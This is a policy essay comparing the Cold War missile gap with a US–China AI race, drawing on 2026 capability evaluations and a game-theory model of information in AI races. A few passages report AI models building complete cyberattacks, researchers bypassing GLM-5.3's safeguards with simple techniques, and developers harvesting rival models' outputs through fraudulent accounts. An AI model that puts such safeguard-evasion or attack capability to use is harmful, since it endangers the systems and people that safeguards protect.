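Ellsberg is Belfield's main example of what happens otherwise. In his first summer at RAND, he worked seventy-hour weeks and didn't join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively "on a wrong problem" and made the world less safe. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of secret insight among people who work on AI risk, some of whom also opt out of their pensions.

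Ellsberg's regret is good evidence that clever and sincere people can spend years on an illusory threat, but weaker evidence about what the Soviet Union wanted. He took the tiny missile force to mean that Khrushchev had deliberately given up a crash programme, which he thought "virtually demolished" the idea that Moscow sought world conquest. The CIA had a more mundane explanation, that the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome. Hitler also had practical reasons for not pursuing a crash programme. A rival that holds back for practical reasons may start later, when conditions change.

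### Hindsight and selection

One reader thought Belfield's essay suffered from hindsight bias. He argued that people who are very unsure about an adversary should weigh the possible outcomes, and that in the early 1940s one of these was a Nazi regime with the only atomic bombs in the world. He thought the American decision to build the bomb was right given what people knew. The same reasoning applies to Belfield's "AGI gap". If losing to China would be a catastrophe, a 10% chance of losing could justify a sprint.

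Belfield largely accepted the point. He said the American decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, but that accurate information would still have been valuable at the time. He could have added that the reader's reasoning assumes the sprint itself is fairly safe. Belfield worries that a sprint for AI could cause the catastrophe, in which case both sprinting and holding back risk terrible outcomes.

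Another reader pointed out that Rotblat had acted on information available to every scientist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and that very few others quit. People who have invested heavily in a project are slow to abandon it, even when the reason for it has gone. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, and noted that the United States did not slow down on ICBMs in 1960–62 either. Both of his cases suggest that better intelligence can calm an AI race only if it arrives before governments and companies have committed themselves.

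Belfield chose two cases in which Americans overestimated a rival, and a reader of the essay also complained that cases in which they underestimated one had no effect on his conclusions. Belfield mentions one such case himself. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after the United States.

Belfield conceded that the essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate as proof of a general pattern. He had not surveyed all the cases, and critics could say he had picked the ones that fitted. He wanted only to give people, perhaps a machine learning researcher who knew little history, a story to remember when told they were in a race. Hatz (2025) gives this defence some support in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She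 argues that a cautionary lesson needs much less similarity between the two fields than copying a policy would.

The defence works, but it leaves only the modest claim that the missile gap is a reason to check whether China is racing. The case gives little reason to expect a particular answer, and a good check would also reveal a rival that people had underestimated.

### Advice to governments

Later in 2022 Belfield and a co-author, Ruhl, turned the essay into advice for policymakers in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They accept that some sprints are justified, and say that American scientists were "surely right" to back the bomb in 1942 given the little they knew. They worry about what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that poorly matches the dangers a country faces.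 They argue that AI may be especially prone to it because outsiders find software hard to verify and a country can easily fake progress. Khrushchev had done much the same with missiles. They conclude that governments should gather intelligence vigorously on rivals' capabilities and intentions, and be sceptical of alarms about an "AI gap" with China.

Like the essay, the article relies on the missile gap rather than the speech, which it never mentions. It also repeats the essay's mistake about the four missiles and its exaggerated claim about secrecy.

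Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) addresses the same concern in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She proposes that if the US government took direct control of AGI development, it should devote significant intelligence resources to "the true state of Chinese AI progress". Analysts could monitor Chinese data centres' electricity use, track chip smuggling and keep lists of the most important companies and researchers. She argues that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race will accept more danger. Her example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 prompted talk of a "Sputnik moment", although later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted its performance.

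She cites the Bulletin article for her history but uses only its Manhattan Project half, and mentions neither the missile gap nor Gilpatric. The missile gap would have supported one of her best recommendations, which is to keep the people who assess China separate from the people who build AGI. Otherwise the builders could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles are an obvious example of this problem.

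Accurate intelligence would be just as useful to a government that wanted to win the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls it essential to any strategy of keeping an American advantage. Such a government would need to know how good Chinese models and chips are, and whether China could get advanced models through theft or open release. The usual way to measure a model is to test it, and the paper warns that this is harder when the model belongs to an adversary.

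### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei still holds that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks what a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long.

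Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, answered Amodei with the race narrative, siding with President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". By the time China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the United States later that month, Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, saw no chance of a pause. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also describes a tight contest in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), but he warns against staying ahead at the expense of safety.

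Vagle (2026) brought the missile gap into this dispute on 6 October with *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, an article on the law and security website Just Security. Vagle rejects the argument that pacing American AI would let China win, saying it "misreads Beijing's capabilities". His title compares the fear of China's AI to the false belief in a missile gap in the late 1950s, and the comparison does not depend on anything Gilpatric said.

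Vagle's claim is about what China can do, whereas Belfield first asks whether a rival is trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which also considers intentions, finds that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But it warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. A government can change its mind quickly, perhaps in response to what Americans say about it, so evidence about China's intentions is a weak answer to Leavy. Evidence that China lacks the means to overtake a slower United States would answer him directly.

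## How far the case fits AI

### Behind, or narrowly ahead

People who believed in the missile gap feared that the United States was behind, whereas most people who now urge a race on AI say it is narrowly ahead. Evidence that America leads would therefore not refute them. They disagree with their critics about how large the lead is, whether it is shrinking, and how much a slowdown would reduce it.

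The most detailed government measurement of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

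On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. The two companies' models were close on well-known public tests and far apart on tests that developers could not easily prepare for:

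| Test | Availability | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | public | 96% | 90% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | public | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | mostly withheld | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | withheld | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | built by CAISI from an outside platform | 71% | 32% |

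CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. But an American agency still chose the tests, and a different mix would give a different number of months.

The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). One Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3% by October. A gap of a few per cent can still mean a lag of many months, because scores bunch together once most good models can solve most of a test. But the fall from 10–15% suggests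 that China was catching up on at least some kinds of work.

The results in cybersecurity changed quickly. In July, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes part of the work, which tested whether a model given a software flaw can build a complete attack on it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

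Two months later another Chinese company, Zhipu, had a much stronger model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks by itself. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model with that ability five months earlier. Barry, of the research organisation Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier American models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a slightly longer lag.

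In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their conclusion is not fully independent evidence, because they relied partly on Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in the result, though Barry's figure is close to Anthropic's.

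Forecasts also differ. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3–12 months behind but catching up fast, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag might grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

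These measurements support Vagle's view that China is behind, but they do not show that the United States could slow down safely. Suppose both countries advance at the same speed, and the United States then halves its pace while China maintains its own. An eight-month lead would last sixteen months, and a three-month lead would last six. Neither is very long compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

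This calculation treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress, which is doubtful. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, and they would slow down too. The committees used their finding to argue for stronger defences against copying, but it also weakens the claim that a pause would give China the lead. How much it weakens that claim depends on how much progress Chinese companies could make without copying, which nobody has measured.

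### What intelligence can see

A missile launcher of 1961 was large, stayed in one place and had one purpose, so analysts who identified one knew roughly what it could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI "escapes easy counting". Data centres are also large and stay in one place, and they use a lot of electricity, so satellites and power records can help show how much computing a country has. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model, running an old one for customers or doing work unrelated to advanced AI.

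Analysts do have one advantage that the CIA lacked. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computers can run and test the models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips in the cloud and reproduced one of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

That access depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies also may not release every model they build. Anthropic kept its first model with strong hacking abilities from the general public and gave it to selected defenders instead. CAISI's eight-month estimate compares publicly released models, so it could understate the American lead if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, or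 overstate it if Chinese companies hold back more.

Estimating a hidden model's abilities from the computing power used to train it is harder than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Outsiders made these errors about a company in an open society, whose models they could use every day, and they are unlikely to do better with a secretive laboratory in China.

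If strong models need less compute than outsiders believed, a country short of chips may be closer to building them than its chip supply suggests. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million days on one chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 100 days on about 29,000 such chips. The largest data centres hold several times that many. A run of this size could use just part of an ordinary commercial site, and failing to spot one would be weak evidence that it didn't exist.

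The day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, in a forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user replied that Kaplan had written about only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest could have used more compute. Compute is also needed for experiments and for running finished models, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting chips therefore helps in judging how fast a country could move and how widely it could use AI, but not much in judging how good its best model is today.

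Algorithms are harder to observe than chips. A new training method can consist of a few pages of code and what a handful of people know. Belfield suggests watching what leading researchers publish. This would give some warning if they all went quiet, but companies also keep methods secret for commercial reasons. A developer can also gain ability by copying, without building anything a satellite could photograph. The House committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Stealing a model's weights would be quicker still, because the thief would not have to train anything.

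Even the American government has a limited view of American companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute between uses. An outside observer would want to know the same things about a Chinese laboratory, but could learn them only from people or documents inside it. In 1961 satellite photographs confirmed what Penkovsky had said. For AI, human sources would matter more, and photographs would confirm less of what they said.

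### What China is trying to do

The Chinese government's published policy is mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China said it wanted AI to strengthen every industry and narrow the digital divide for poorer countries, according to an editor's note in Huxiu. Chinese and American officials have both expressed concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

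It is easy to make public statements like these without meaning them, but hostile observers describe a similar strategy. The House committees say that China's State Council ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They quote researchers at a state academy who wanted to combine cheap exports with ties that would make it hard for foreign customers to leave. State investment funds and subsidised compute help Chinese developers bear heavy losses while they undercut American prices. The committees think China plans to make other countries dependent on its technology, as they believe happened with Huawei's telecoms equipment. That would be a serious problem for the United States, but it is a contest for customers and influence, and a country can compete in it without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

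There is evidence that China's ambitions go beyond cheap assistants for factories and shops. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Models such as GLM-5.3 also show that Chinese companies are working on some of the most dangerous abilities at the frontier.

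Some of the evidence that Chinese companies have modest aims may instead reflect a shortage of chips. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasted American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese ones, which work more efficiently and may give up some performance. A company that cannot buy enough chips will use them efficiently whatever it hopes to build. The CIA had faced the same difficulty in judging Soviet aims from a small missile force. If export controls are holding Chinese companies back, those companies could speed up as soon as chips become easier to get.

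Intentions also differ within China. Alibaba's goals are not the State Council's, and officials could later adopt or forbid them. The public record shows only that the Chinese government has not openly committed itself to what Belfield calls a sprint. The clearest official call for one came from the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. That recommendation would alarm a Chinese analyst looking for signs that a rival had begun to race more than anything in the AI Plus plan would alarm an American analyst.

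### Whether better information would calm a race

Belfield and others assume that accurate information about a rival makes a race safer. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a mathematical model to ask when this is true.

Two players, which can be countries or companies, race to build a powerful AI. Each begins with a capability *x*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Being careful slows a player down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both players.

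A player values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other player's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a player does not mind who wins, but if *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so caution benefits only the winner.

The better performer usually wins, but not always. If the players' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that the first one wins is

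1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. Higher values of *m* generally make the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then adds more to the chance of winning.

Emery and his colleagues compared three situations:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Neither player knows even its own capability. This is never more dangerous than the alternatives, since nobody can tell whether cutting corners would pay.
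- **Private capabilities.** Each player knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weak players take the most risks, and sometimes they win.
- **Public capabilities.** Both players know both capabilities. If they are far apart, they can afford to be careful. If they are close, both cut corners.

AI companies know a good deal about their own models, so the practical choice is between the private and public cases. Disclosure helps when it reveals a wide gap but does harm when the gap is narrow. The harm is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. In that case, under public information, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, a lead of 0.45 brings a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings a 90% chance.

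Whether disclosure raises or lowers the risk of disaster, averaged over all possible gaps, depends on *m*, which measures how decisive the race is. In one simulation, with *e* at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, disclosure raised the risk only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races it lowered the risk, because players who learned that they were far apart became much more careful.

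This weakens the case for repeating Gilpatric's announcement for AI. In 1961 the United States had a wide lead, and news of a wide lead should calm a race. The 2026 measurements show a gap of months, and in a decisive race, publicising a narrow lead could make both sides less careful. Whether a lead of months counts as narrow depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody knows. Emery and his colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes from adding compute to known methods, and less so if researchers must search for new ones. Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms therefore suggests a less decisive race. People who expect AI to take over AI research would predict a more decisive one, since a small lead might then grow very quickly.

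The model also leaves out the most important development after Gilpatric's speech, which was that the Soviet Union spent the next ten years catching up while the United States kept building despite its lead. The model's players choose only once and their capabilities never change, so a player who learns that it is behind cannot catch up. In a real race, information that slows the race this year could speed it up later.

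In an extended version of the model, the losing player's AI can also cause disaster. For plausible values, the risk rises as the loser's safety matters more, partly because players who are behind cut more corners and partly because each player relies on the other to be careful. The threat from the loser's AI is realistic. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and nobody can recall the model because its weights are public. A country can be well behind in AI and still release something dangerous, so the US would have a reason to negotiate with China over safety even if it had firm proof that it was ahead.

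### Rivalry between American companies

American AI companies would still compete with one another if Americans stopped fearing China. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three US companies at the frontier. They want the same customers, investors and researchers, and none can be sure the others would slow down if it did. Emery's model also applies to this competition, since its players can be companies. Each company can see from public tests roughly how close its rivals are, and the model predicts the least caution between close rivals.

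The Air Force and the Navy also competed with each other during the missile build-up, and a lower count of Soviet launchers did not end that rivalry. McNamara could settle it by fixing the number of missiles, because both services answered to him. No official has such authority over the AI companies, although Congress could create it.

The companies have begun to discuss limits among themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record of "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that each company commit to common limits, and cross each one only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's record and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. He also pointed out that the measure doesn't cover reinforcement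 learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still make its models considerably more capable.
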